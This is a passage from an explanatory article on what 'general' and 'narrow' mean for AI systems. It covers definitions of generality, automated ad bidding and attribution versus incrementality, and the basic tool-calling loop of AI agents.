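# What "general intelligence" means in practice: coordinating work across domains versus optimising one task

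## What do "general" and "narrow" mean when said of an AI system?

A "narrow" AI system does one task or a few closely related ones, while a "general" system can attempt many kinds of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of a narrow system. The usual example of a general one is a chat assistant that translates letters, writes code and explains tax forms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that would match people across most or all mental work, but researchers have never agreed on what would count as one.

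People use "general" for several different properties, not just different degrees of one, and a system can have one of these properties without the others. A shop owner who hears that an assistant is general may expect it to run her advertisements, newsletter and website together. A psychologist may expect it to pick up a new game quickly. An assistant could meet either expectation without meeting the other, and it could answer questions on many subjects without meeting either.

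### The parts of an AI system

A model is a mathematical function that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program compares the model's outputs with examples, or scores them, and adjusts the numbers to make better outputs more likely. A large language model, the kind behind chat assistants, is trained mostly on text and, on its own, produces only text.

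To act on other software, a model needs a connection to it, which many applications provide through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program operate another. An email service's API might have commands to create and schedule messages. Developers offer such commands to the model as tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test agents, describes a tool as a function that the system can call, and a tool call as a response that sets the tool running. The harness is the software around the model that provides the tools, carries out the calls, returns the results and controls which instructions and stored notes reach the model. An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a harness, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it stops.

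Not everyone uses "agent" this way. Lassiter and Bent found no accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A workflow script, which follows a fixed sequence of steps across applications that a person wrote in advance, could therefore count as an agent under OpenAI's wording but not under Anthropic's, because it doesn't choose its own steps.

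To compare systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

A narrow optimiser adjusts a fixed set of variables to raise one fixed measure. For example, an automatic bidding system for online advertisements raises or lowers the bid in each auction to get the most sales per dollar, but it cannot rewrite the newsletter that the same customers receive. A general model has learned from broad data and can attempt many kinds of task from instructions, without retraining for each. ChatGPT is the best-known example.

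### Four properties behind one word

The most common meaning of "general" is breadth, or how many kinds of task a system can do acceptably. This number doesn't depend on what produced the skills.

Transfer is the change in performance on one task that comes from learning another, and it can be negative. A model may do well at both chess problems and arithmetic because its training data included plenty of each. It then has breadth, but learning chess has not affected its arithmetic. You cannot tell from the scores on the two tasks whether transfer occurred. To find out, someone has to vary what the model learns.

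Learning efficiency is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience. A model that needed a million examples to learn each of a thousand tasks would be broad but inefficient at learning.

Orchestration means choosing, ordering and reconciling actions in several applications to reach one goal. For example, when a product sells out, a shop needs to pause the product's advertisements, remove it from the next day's newsletter and move it down the search results on the shop's own site. A workflow script can coordinate all three applications without having learned anything it could transfer to another task. If the shop changes its newsletter provider, the script may well fail until a person rewrites it.

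Conversely, a chat model without tools can explain each of the steps but carry out none of them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 of 2022 as relatively high in generality because it could translate, advise and retrieve information, but notes that it could not act online without a person.

### Generality as performance across many tasks

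The most ambitious definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They went through definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The symbol π stands for the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action from the history so far, even a person pushing buttons. The symbol μ stands for an environment, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number that shows how good the present situation is, and it defines the agent's goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and keeps the coins if the guess was right. With fair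 coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and switches to guessing none or two.

V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. Σ sums the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's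 universal intelligence.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure because its V is very high for chess but low nearly everywhere else, and chess carries little weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program would outrank Deep Blue. The program only keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation, but it gains a little in an enormous number of simple environments. This perhaps counterintuitive ranking follows directly from rewarding breadth.

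The formula also partly measures learning efficiency, since an agent that learns slowly misses reward in any environment that offers it from the start. It does not measure transfer between environments, because the agent enters each one with an empty history. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest resetting the agent between some trials. An environment that requires orchestration, such as an office with an advertising account, a mailing list and a website, could in principle be included in the sum, but a program describing it would be long, so its weight would be close to zero.

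Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate it and conceded that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". The weights are also open to dispute. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because the weights determine how agents rank. Legg and Hutter admit that the order of two agents can change with the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure program length.

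Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected score over some distribution of tasks, without trying to cover all possible tasks or assuming that a hidden trait called intelligence produces the scores. They also want evaluators to track how success falls as difficulty rises, because two models can have the same mean although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Someone still has to choose the distribution. A shop owner would choose a very different one from a mathematician, and a model could be general on one and mediocre on the other.

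*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI systems on a grid called "Levels of AGI" rather than by a single number. One axis is performance, meaning how a system compares with people on a given task. The other is generality, defined as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025). According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the performance levels start at "No AI", followed by "Emerging", for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general column. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a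 narrow Virtuoso, while the chat models of the time were general but only Emerging.

This again defines generality as breadth, but adds a standard of quality. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the abilities of a general system. They rate autonomy, the closest thing in their scheme to acting on one's own, on a separate scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone who wants to forecast a system's impact needs to know how general it is. This objection is fair to the grid but less fair to the definition behind it, since a "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. Their own scale runs from 0 to 5: no ability in any domain (0), a single speciality (1), a family of related tasks such as board games (2), several domains that call on different abilities (3), the majority of human cognitive domains (4) and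 all of them (5). They also grade three other properties from 0 to 5: autonomy (action without outside direction), efficacy (causal impact on the surroundings) and goal complexity. They then grade four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
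| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades are two authors' judgements, not measurements, and newer models have long since replaced both language models in the table. They still illustrate that, in this scheme, the ability to pursue many subgoals at once is separate from the range of domains a system can work in. The Waymo car scores 4 for goal complexity because it has to balance route, obstacles, traffic rules and passenger comfort, but only 2 for generality because it does all of this within driving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a browser and send commands through APIs, scores above ChatGPT-3.5 in every column except generality, where the two are level.

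### Generality as the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues against using performance to judge whether a system is generally intelligent. We can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing the game, so the person must have learned it using abilities that would also serve for other tasks. The same inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in a different way.

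He describes two such routes. In the first, engineers write their own knowledge into the program. If an engineer builds a chatbot by typing in an answer for every possible question, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. In the second, they supply more and more training data. Chollet illustrates this with a lookup table that stores a good response for each of a vast number of game situations and finds the nearest match when a new one arrives. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while generalising hardly at all. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its being opened to the public.

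Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could anticipate, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formal version has two phases. During training, the system writes a "skill program" that responds to a situation in the task. A scoring function returns a score and some feedback, and the system revises itself and writes a new program. During evaluation, the last program handles new situations without further input from the system. Chollet treats skill as a property of that program and intelligence as a property of the system that wrote it.

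Chollet also sorts systems by how far they generalise. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when a classifier recognises a cat in a photograph it has not processed before. Broad generalisation means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet uses "generality" for this kind within the range of human experience. He held that the deep-learning systems of 2019 managed only local generalisation, but this judgement predates today's general models. At each level he asks whether the situation was new to the developers as well as to the system, because a system can seem flexible when its developers have prepared it for that situation.

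This definition isolates learning efficiency. Like Legg and Hutter's, its basic version leaves out transfer between tasks, because the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. Chollet notes that one could extend the scheme to a system that keeps learning from task to task.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence can be reduced to it. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Dhar and colleagues compared models' ARC scores with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found limited correlation. This is a reason not to use ARC to choose an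 assistant, but it does little to undermine Chollet's definition, since he never claimed that fast learners give the most popular answers. He also concedes that task performance is a perfectly good measure when the task is all that anyone wants. An advertiser who cares only about sales per dollar is in that position.

### Who does the adapting?

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, sorts definitions of AGI into four families and finds each inadequate. The book is an independent, single-author monograph that reports no experiments, so its claims rest only on argument, but the sorting is useful.

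Task-breadth definitions require a system to perform any intellectual task that a person can. The list of such tasks is open-ended, "comparable to a competent human" means different things for different tasks, and a system with enough narrow skills can come close to meeting the definition. Task-transfer definitions, as Kriuk calls them, require a system to be able to learn any such task from a reasonable amount of experience. Despite the name, they are more about how efficiently a system learns than about whether learning one task helps with another. Their weakness is that they leave unclear whether learning means seeing a few examples in the prompt, some further training, or training from scratch.

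Capability-ensemble definitions list faculties such as reasoning, planning, memory and perception. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, lists ten abilities that add up to one score, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives a taxonomy of human cognition. Kriuk objects that no such list is ever complete and that a bundle of separate abilities may not amount to general intelligence. The remaining family of definitions is based on a single mechanism from which everything else would follow, such as a universal method of inference. These mechanisms tend to be uncomputable or too abstract to test. For example, no computer can run AIXI, the theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula.

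Kriuk proposes another meaning for "narrow": a system is narrow if a person has to change it from outside whenever circumstances call for different behaviour. By that standard most large language models are narrow, however many subjects they cover, because people keep rewriting their prompts, retraining them and choosing which documents they receive. The definition draws attention to integration work, the effort a person puts into making separate tools serve one goal, which a count of tasks leaves out. Taken strictly, it is too broad, because an employee who changes course when a manager sends new instructions would also be narrow. It works better as a measure of how much outside adjustment a system needs, and Kriuk does allow for degrees.

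### Where orchestration fits

None of these definitions treats work across separate applications as its own category. Legg and Hutter's sum would include it at a negligible weight, and Chollet's benchmark contains no applications. Lists of faculties include planning, but planning is only part of the job when three programs contain conflicting information about the same product. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closest when they write that advanced agents can "orchestrate multi-step plans", but they classify this ability under goal complexity rather than generality.

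Handling the sold-out product correctly does not show that an agent is general. A script inside the harness may have fixed the order of the steps, the developers may have trained the model on those same applications, or the shop owner may have written instructions that settled every conflict beforehand. The result would look the same in each case, but the credit would belong largely to a person. To rule out these explanations, testers have to give the agent applications and goals that neither it nor its developers had prepared for, in enough different combinations that luck could not explain its success.

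## What does a narrow optimiser do, and why must a person join several together?

An online shop often runs several narrow optimisers at once. One sets bids for its search advertisements, another sets bids on social media, and a third chooses when each subscriber gets the newsletter. Each makes far more decisions than a person could, but uses only its own data and optimises only its own measure. A person still has to divide the money between them and check whether the sales they report are real.

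Automated bidding shows most clearly what such a tool does, and the mathematics behind it is short.

### How an automatic bidder decides what to pay

Whenever someone opens a page or types a query, the search engine or social network auctions the chance to show that person an advertisement, and the auction ends before the page has finished loading. Each showing of an advertisement is called an impression.

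Advertisers used to set their own bids, for example one for each group of keywords. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), describes the newer arrangement, in which the advertiser gives a goal and a limit, such as the most sales for a daily budget, and software converts them into a bid for every auction.

The software first predicts what an impression is worth. Models trained on past auctions estimate how likely the person is to click, and how likely they are to buy after clicking. If the chance of a click is 2%, the chance of a purchase after a click is 5% and a purchase brings in $80, the impression is worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $80, or 8 cents. Google's version, Smart Bidding, uses more than 20 signals at the moment of the auction, including the device, location, time of day and query, according to *Explaining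 AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026).

The software then has to choose which impressions to buy. Write v for the predicted value of an impression, p for its price and B for the budget, and let x be 1 if the bidder wins the auction and 0 if it loses. The problem is to

maximise Σ v·x while keeping Σ p·x ≤ B.

If the bidder knew every price in advance, it could rank the impressions by value per dollar, v/p, and buy from the top of the list until the money ran out. *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (2021) compares this to packing a knapsack. If λ is the ratio at which the money runs out, an impression is worth buying when v/p is greater than λ, or equivalently when p is less than v/λ. One can think of λ as the value a dollar would buy elsewhere, so v − λp is the bidder's net gain from buying the impression.

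In a second-price auction, a bidder can follow the buying rule from the previous paragraph without knowing the price p beforehand. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the price for any one bidder is the highest bid from anyone else, and its own bid affects only whether it wins. If it bids exactly v/λ, it wins whenever p is below v/λ and loses whenever p is above it, as the rule requires.

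For example, a bidder might have a budget of 9 for four auctions. If λ is 1.5, the bidder divides each value by 1.5 and bids the result.

| Auction | Value v | Price p | Value per dollar | Bid v/1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.67 | wins, pays 4 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 5.33 | wins, pays 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.00 | loses |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.67 | wins, pays 1 |

The bidder spends exactly 9 and gets a value of 22. With λ at 1 it would bid the full value each time, win all four auctions and owe 14. With λ at 2.2 it would lose auction B, leave 4 of its budget unspent and get only 14 in value. Any λ between 1.2 and 2 gives the same result as 1.5.

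No other affordable selection can beat 22, and λ can be used to prove this. For any positive λ, the total value of an affordable selection is at most λB plus the sum of the positive values of v − λp. Here λB is 13.5, and auctions A, B and D add 4, 2 and 2.5. C is left out because its v − λp is negative. The upper bound is therefore 22, which the bidder has already reached.

A real bidder has to find λ as it goes along. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, it can estimate λ from past data and then correct it with a control loop. A simple loop calculates an average spend per auction by dividing the budget by the expected number of auctions. If the bidder pays more than this average, the loop raises λ, which lowers later bids. If the bidder pays less or loses the auction, the loop lowers λ. For a bidder that maximises value minus cost, researchers have proved that if the auctions are random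 draws from one unchanging distribution, the total shortfall against perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average shortfall per auction becomes negligible over many auctions.

The rule does not always find the best bids. If the budget in the example were 8, the best purchase would be A and B, for a value of 18, but no single λ produces it, because any bid high enough to win B also wins D. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) notes that scaling all bids by one number is optimal when each item contributes almost nothing to the total, a condition that nearly holds for an advertiser who enters millions of auctions. The type of auction matters more. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid is no longer proportional to the value. Google's ad exchange moved to first-price auctions in 2019.

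Many advertisers set a target cost per sale, either instead of a budget or alongside one. The loop then raises bids while the average cost is below the target and lowers them when it is above. Multiplying all bids by the same number is still common, according to *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026).

So the system consists of a prediction and one or two adjustable numbers. It can do this job extremely well and still keep buying ad impressions for a product that sold out an hour ago, because stock is not one of its variables.

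### Send times, search rankings and app installs

An email send-time tool has a different problem, because it has to learn by trying. HubSpot, a marketing software company, treated the choice of hour as a contextual bandit in *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2018). A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns the result of only that option. HubSpot's options are the possible sending times, the context is a set of facts about the email, such as the sender's time zone, and the reward is whether the recipient opens it, clicks on it or replies. If an email sent at 9 a.m. goes unopened, the algorithm doesn't learn how it would have done at 6 p.m., so it has to send some emails at hours that seem worse, in case its estimates are wrong. The algorithm doesn't write the email or choose the offer, and an opened email may not lead to a sale.

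Search-ranking tools mostly give advice on improving a shop's position in unpaid search results. They show which queries bring visitors, compare the shop's pages with competitors' pages and suggest changes, such as a clearer title or a faster page. The ranking depends on the search engine's rules, which are largely secret, and a change can take weeks to have an effect. A person usually decides which suggestions to follow.

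App-install campaigns work like other automated bidding, except that they predict installs. The advertiser supplies a budget, pictures and text, and often a target cost per install. A campaign can find many cheap installs among people who open an app once and never return, so the advertiser has to decide whether to pay for installs or for a later action, such as a first purchase.

### Why good parts can make a poor whole

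Within a single campaign, an advertiser may set both a budget and a minimum return, and the platform may run a separate control loop for each. Aggarwal and colleagues cite research showing that two such loops, run in sequence without coordination, could perform poorly and break the advertiser's limits. A minimal link between them brought performance close to that of one joint system.

Two tools from different companies are usually not linked, and the shop owner compares them on a dashboard that lists the sales credited to each. This credit is assigned by an attribution rule. Last-click attribution, for instance, credits a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked within a set period, often seven days. The dashboard counts all credited conversions, but the shop profits only from incremental conversions, which are sales or sign-ups that would not have happened without the advertisement.

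Suppose the owner has $10,000 to spend on advertisements, x dollars on search and y dollars on social media. The dashboard attributes 4√x conversions to search and 3√y to social media. Because of the square roots, each extra dollar spent on either channel adds fewer conversions than the one before, as usually happens once a campaign has reached the people most likely to buy.

The owner gets the highest credited total when the last dollar spent on search adds as many conversions as the last dollar spent on social media. An extra dollar adds 2/√x on search and 1.5/√y on social media, and these are equal when y is 9/16 of x. With a $10,000 budget, that means $6,400 on search and $3,600 on social media. The dashboard then shows 4 × 80 + 3 × 60 = 500 conversions.

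Suppose that half of the people who clicked on a search advertisement would otherwise have clicked on the shop's unpaid link in the same results. Search then produces only 2√x incremental conversions, while all the social conversions are incremental. The $6,400/$3,600 split yields 160 + 180 = 340 incremental conversions. Replacing 4 with 2 in the calculation gives a very different best split.

| Search / social media | Credited conversions | Incremental conversions |
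|---|---|---|
| $6,400 / $3,600 | 500 | 340 |
| $3,077 / $6,923 | about 471 | about 361 |

The better split lowers the credited total on the dashboard by 29, so an owner who found it by luck would probably change it back. The mistake comes from how the owner compares the two bidding tools. Both could be working perfectly, since each gets the most credited conversions it can from its budget.

In this example the better split yields only 6% more sales, but the gap grows quickly with the share of search buyers who would have bought anyway. If that share were 90%, the split that scores highest on the dashboard would yield 212 incremental conversions, while the best split would put about $175 into search and yield about 303.

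### eBay's search advertisements

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested the same interaction in a series of large field experiments at eBay. The company had been buying ads on searches for its own name, even though its unpaid link already appeared in the results. In 2012 it stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google, which provided a comparison. Unpaid search replaced about 99.5% of the lost clicks.

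For searches that don't mention eBay, such as searches for a type of product, the company switched off its Google advertisements in roughly 30% of US media markets and left them running elsewhere. Sales in the markets without advertisements barely fell. Blake and colleagues estimated an average return of about −63%, so each dollar spent on advertising returned about 37 cents. The 95% interval is wide, from −124% to −3%, but even its upper end is a small loss.

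Estimates of the return made without experiments had been many times higher. People who search for a product are often about to buy it, so clicks on search advertisements correlate with purchases even when the advertisements have no effect. The advertisements brought in new and infrequent buyers, but most of the money went on clicks from regular customers who would have bought anyway.

Search advertising may still be useful for other companies. eBay was already well known, and someone who typed "eBay" was unlikely to go elsewhere. Without an ad, a small shop whose unpaid link is on the second page of results might lose a customer to a competitor. The experiments also measured short-term effects, and the search market has changed a great deal since 2012.

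Recent figures from social media show a similar gap. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, compared the new users that TikTok's own advertising received credit for with the increase that experiments measured. They call the share of credited users who were not incremental the cannibalisation rate:

C = 1 − (incremental users / credited users)

In the eight results that they report in detail, from two markets, the number of credited users was between 179% and 334% too high. By their formula, between 64% and 77% of those users would have arrived without the advertisements, which is more than the made-up figure of one half in the two-channel example. However, the eight results are a selection from 18 rounds of experiments, and the company withheld the overall size of the error as commercially sensitive.

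*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) used a much larger set of 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms to test how well seven-day last-click figures predict a campaign's incremental conversions per dollar. Last-click figures had an R² of 0.19, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A model trained on some of the experiments and tested on others had an R² of 0.88.

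Bad estimates don't always lead to bad decisions, though. Gordon and colleagues also simulated a choice about each campaign and found that last-click figures led to a different choice from the experiment in 12–20% of cases, compared with 8–12% for their model. An advertiser who only wants to know whether a campaign is worth running can often get by with the dashboard. Dividing a budget is harder, because the answer depends on how much each channel adds and not just on whether it pays for itself. (None of the three is a complete outsider: Gordon and colleagues disclose that Moakler works at Meta, and that the other two used to work there part-time and now hold positions at Amazon.)

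### Can a bigger optimiser do the joining?

If separate tools divide money badly, a single tool that covers all the channels could be the remedy. Marketers have had one for decades, called the marketing-mix model, which statistically relates a company's total sales to its spending on each channel. In a simple version, the sales in a given week are the sum of a baseline, a seasonal effect, a curve for each channel's spending and random variation. The curves flatten as spending rises, and part of the effect of each week's spending usually carries over into later weeks. Once an analyst has estimated the curves, a computer can find the budget split with the highest predicted sales.

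Because the model uses total sales, it doesn't need to attribute each customer to a particular advertisement. If the shop in the example had varied its search spending at random for a year, a mix model could have recovered the true curve, 2√x, and recommended the better split. But shops rarely vary their spending at random. They spend more in December, when people buy more anyway, and a model that separates the two effects badly will attribute Christmas sales to the advertisements.

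Experiments can correct this. Li and colleagues used them to correct attribution figures, but the idea also applies to mix models. They ran experiments on some channels at some times and trained a fairly simple statistical model to predict the measured increase from data available every day, such as the calendar and the volume of advertising. They then replaced the credited figures with the predictions, which removed 91% of the original error when tested on later experiments. After TikTok used the corrected figures to move money, the cannibalisation rate fell by about 15 percentage points, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the new figures.

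The advertising companies sell their own versions of the joint solution. Google's Performance Max, which dates from 2021, spends one budget across Google's advertising space, including search, YouTube and display advertisements on other websites. In principle it can automate what the owner did by hand above, because a bidder that uses the same λ in every channel gets the same value from its last dollar in each. Meta's Advantage+ automates the choice of audience, placement, budget and creative material on Meta's platforms. According to Rijo, the advertiser supplies only an objective, a budget, a country and some pictures and text. Advantage+ began as separate products for shopping and for app installs. Meta (2025) told developers that it would phase these out in favour of ordinary sales and app campaigns with the automated settings switched on.

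These products are still narrow optimisers. They have more variables than a single bidder, but the variables and the measure are fixed. Performance Max cannot move money to Meta or take a product out of the newsletter. The measure can also have the same flaw as the dashboard, on a larger scale. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of buying if she gets the advertisement and a 9% chance if she doesn't, while another has a 4% chance with it and 1% without. A bidder that values impressions by the chance of a credited sale will offer two and a half times as much for the first person, although the advertisement adds three percentage points to the second person's chance of buying and only one to the first's.

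Experiments suggest that something like this happens with Advantage+, though most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell either the advertising or the testing. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Meta advertised a 12% lower cost per purchase, based on 15 A/B tests. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* explains that an A/B test compares two versions of a campaign and doesn't include a group that sees no advertisements. The test therefore cannot show how many purchases would have happened anyway. The delivery algorithm may also show the two versions to different kinds of people, so part of the difference in results may come from the audience.

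*The Meta Report* (2025) draws on 640 experiments by Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments. Haus's main method, according to AdExchanger, is to turn advertisements off in some regions and compare total sales. On Meta's own figures, Advantage+, its automated campaign tool, returned 2.4% more per dollar than campaigns set up by hand. In head-to-head experiments, it returned 12% less in incremental sales through the brands' own online shops, and the manual campaigns did better for 58% of brands. Advantage+ was 9% ahead halfway through but later fell behind, which fits Haus's explanation that it is very good at finding people who are about to buy.

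Haus's clients spend an average of $14 million a year on Meta, so they don't represent small shops, and the report gives no margins of error for these comparisons. Haus also stands to gain commercially from doubts about the platforms' figures, but it didn't conclude that advertisers should abandon automation. Advantage+ outperformed manual campaigns for 42% of brands and brought in a slightly larger share of new customers (70%, compared with 65%).

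Meta has since offered a setting called Incremental Attribution, which directs the system towards sales that the advertisement is likely to have caused. In the first year of experiments, campaigns with this setting earned 0.80 times the incremental return of standard campaigns. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) puts the ratio at 1.26 for July 2025 to June 2026, with an 80% interval from 1.11 to 1.43. Some of the change came from a different mix of companies, since the gain was largest for brands that sell only through their own sites (1.38) and almost absent for those that also sell elsewhere (1.02). Still, the rise suggests that a narrow optimiser can improve considerably when someone gives it a better measure.

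The evidence on Performance Max is thinner and mixed. Its default settings combine searches for the advertiser's own brand with all other searches, which raises the eBay problem again. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) compared campaigns with and without brand searches. Excluding brand searches produced more incremental revenue in exactly half of the experiments, and 24% more on average. It also cut the cost of acquiring a new customer by 19% to 60% in every experiment that counted new customers.

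The kitchenware company Caraway got the opposite result. Haus' *Caraway Maximizes PMax via 3-Cell Incrementality Test* describes how the company divided the United States into three comparable parts: one with the full Performance Max campaign, one with the campaign but without brand searches, and one without Performance Max. Google's figures overstated the full campaign's effect by 33%, but it still produced 1.95 times as much revenue as the version without brand searches, so applying the eBay result to Caraway would have been an expensive mistake.

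### Would a general agent do better?

In the two-channel example, replacing the narrow tools with a general system would not solve the problem if it had only the same dashboard, because the dashboard doesn't show whether every credited search sale is real. A capable agent asked to divide $10,000 using that dashboard will find 4√x and 3√y and recommend $6,400 and $3,600. The dashboard would show the same numbers if every credited search sale were real, so the agent can't distinguish the two cases by reasoning about those numbers.

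A general model was probably trained on accounts of the eBay experiments and similar work, so it may flag the search figure as doubtful, which a bidding tool will never do. But the shop cannot get its own figure from published studies, as the contrast between eBay and Caraway shows.

Somebody has to run an experiment to get that number. If the shop paused its search advertisements in a random half of its regions, the sales credited to search ads there would drop to zero, but total sales would fall by only half that amount, showing that the other half would have come through unpaid search anyway. This test would measure only the average effect of all the search spending. To find the best split, the shop also needs to know what the last few hundred dollars add, so it has to test more than one level of spending.

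An agent with access to the accounts and permission to lose some sales could run such a test, but so could a person with a spreadsheet. Learning from the results doesn't take a general model either. For dividing a budget, the right data and the right measure matter more than generality. The model Gordon and colleagues built predicts one number for one kind of campaign, and it does far better than last-click figures because it learned from experiments.

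The case for a general system is stronger where nobody has written down the variables or the measure. Much of the integration work that these products leave to people is of this kind:

- Someone has to choose the goal. Meta requires an optimisation goal for every campaign, and no bidding tool can work out whether a new customer is worth three times as much to the business as a returning one.
- The total budget and its division between companies are still the advertiser's decision, since Google's product doesn't buy space on Meta and Meta's doesn't buy space on Google.
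- Experiments need design and judgement. Practical Ecommerce's *3 Performance Max Updates for 2026* lists three types that advertisers can now run on Performance Max, including one that measures what it adds to other campaigns. Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max* lets the advertiser choose which campaigns count as comparable, and Google chooses them if the advertiser does not.
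- Exceptions need attention too, such as whether to bid on the shop's own name. According to PPC Land, advertisers couldn't control this in Performance Max until 2023, by which time retailers had spent millions on such searches.
- Facts have to move between tools, not only when a product sells out but also when a price changes or a customer returns an order.
- Tools can also work against each other without any error in either. A newsletter that offers 20% off will bring in buyers on the same day that a search campaign pays for clicks at full price, and a person has to decide which of the two should give way.

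## How does a general model coordinate many applications?

An agent connects applications by calling them one at a time and keeping a written record of each call and its result. In an online shop, the model that drafts the newsletter received the search-advertising report a few steps earlier, so anything in that report can affect the newsletter. Much of the integration work in such a shop is spotting these connections and acting on them.

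### The loop

The harness first gives the model a goal, any standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model usually begins by writing a plan in ordinary text, which it can rewrite at any point. It then picks the tool whose description best fits the next step and writes a call to it, such as a request for last month's search queries. When the result comes back, the model continues with the plan or changes it.

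After the last step, the agent should check the outcome, for example by fetching the web page it just edited, because a reply of "success" may only mean that the application accepted the command. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches its limit on steps or spending.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, express the loop in three short equations, slightly simplified here:

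a(t) = π(h(t))

o(t) = E(a(t))

h(t+1) = h(t) followed by (a(t), o(t))

The history starts with the task. The model reads the history and chooses an action, the applications carry it out and return a result, and the harness adds both the action and the result to the history.

The model doesn't change during the loop, so a price from step 3 can influence step 30 only if it is still in the model's input or the agent fetches it again. The input has a maximum length. In Kim and colleagues' definition, the harness cuts the history when it grows too long, while other harnesses summarise older steps or let the model save notes to a file. Each method can lose a detail that matters later. The history can also go out of date. If a shop sells its last pair of boots while the agent is writing an email about them, the history still shows one pair in stock until the agent checks again.

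An agent may carry nothing over from one job to the next. Zapier Agents is a commercial product that connects models to many other companies' applications. According to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry, it has no persistent memory between sessions, although users can give it access to chosen data. Once set up, it runs in the background and asks for help when it meets an error or an ambiguity.

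### One product launch

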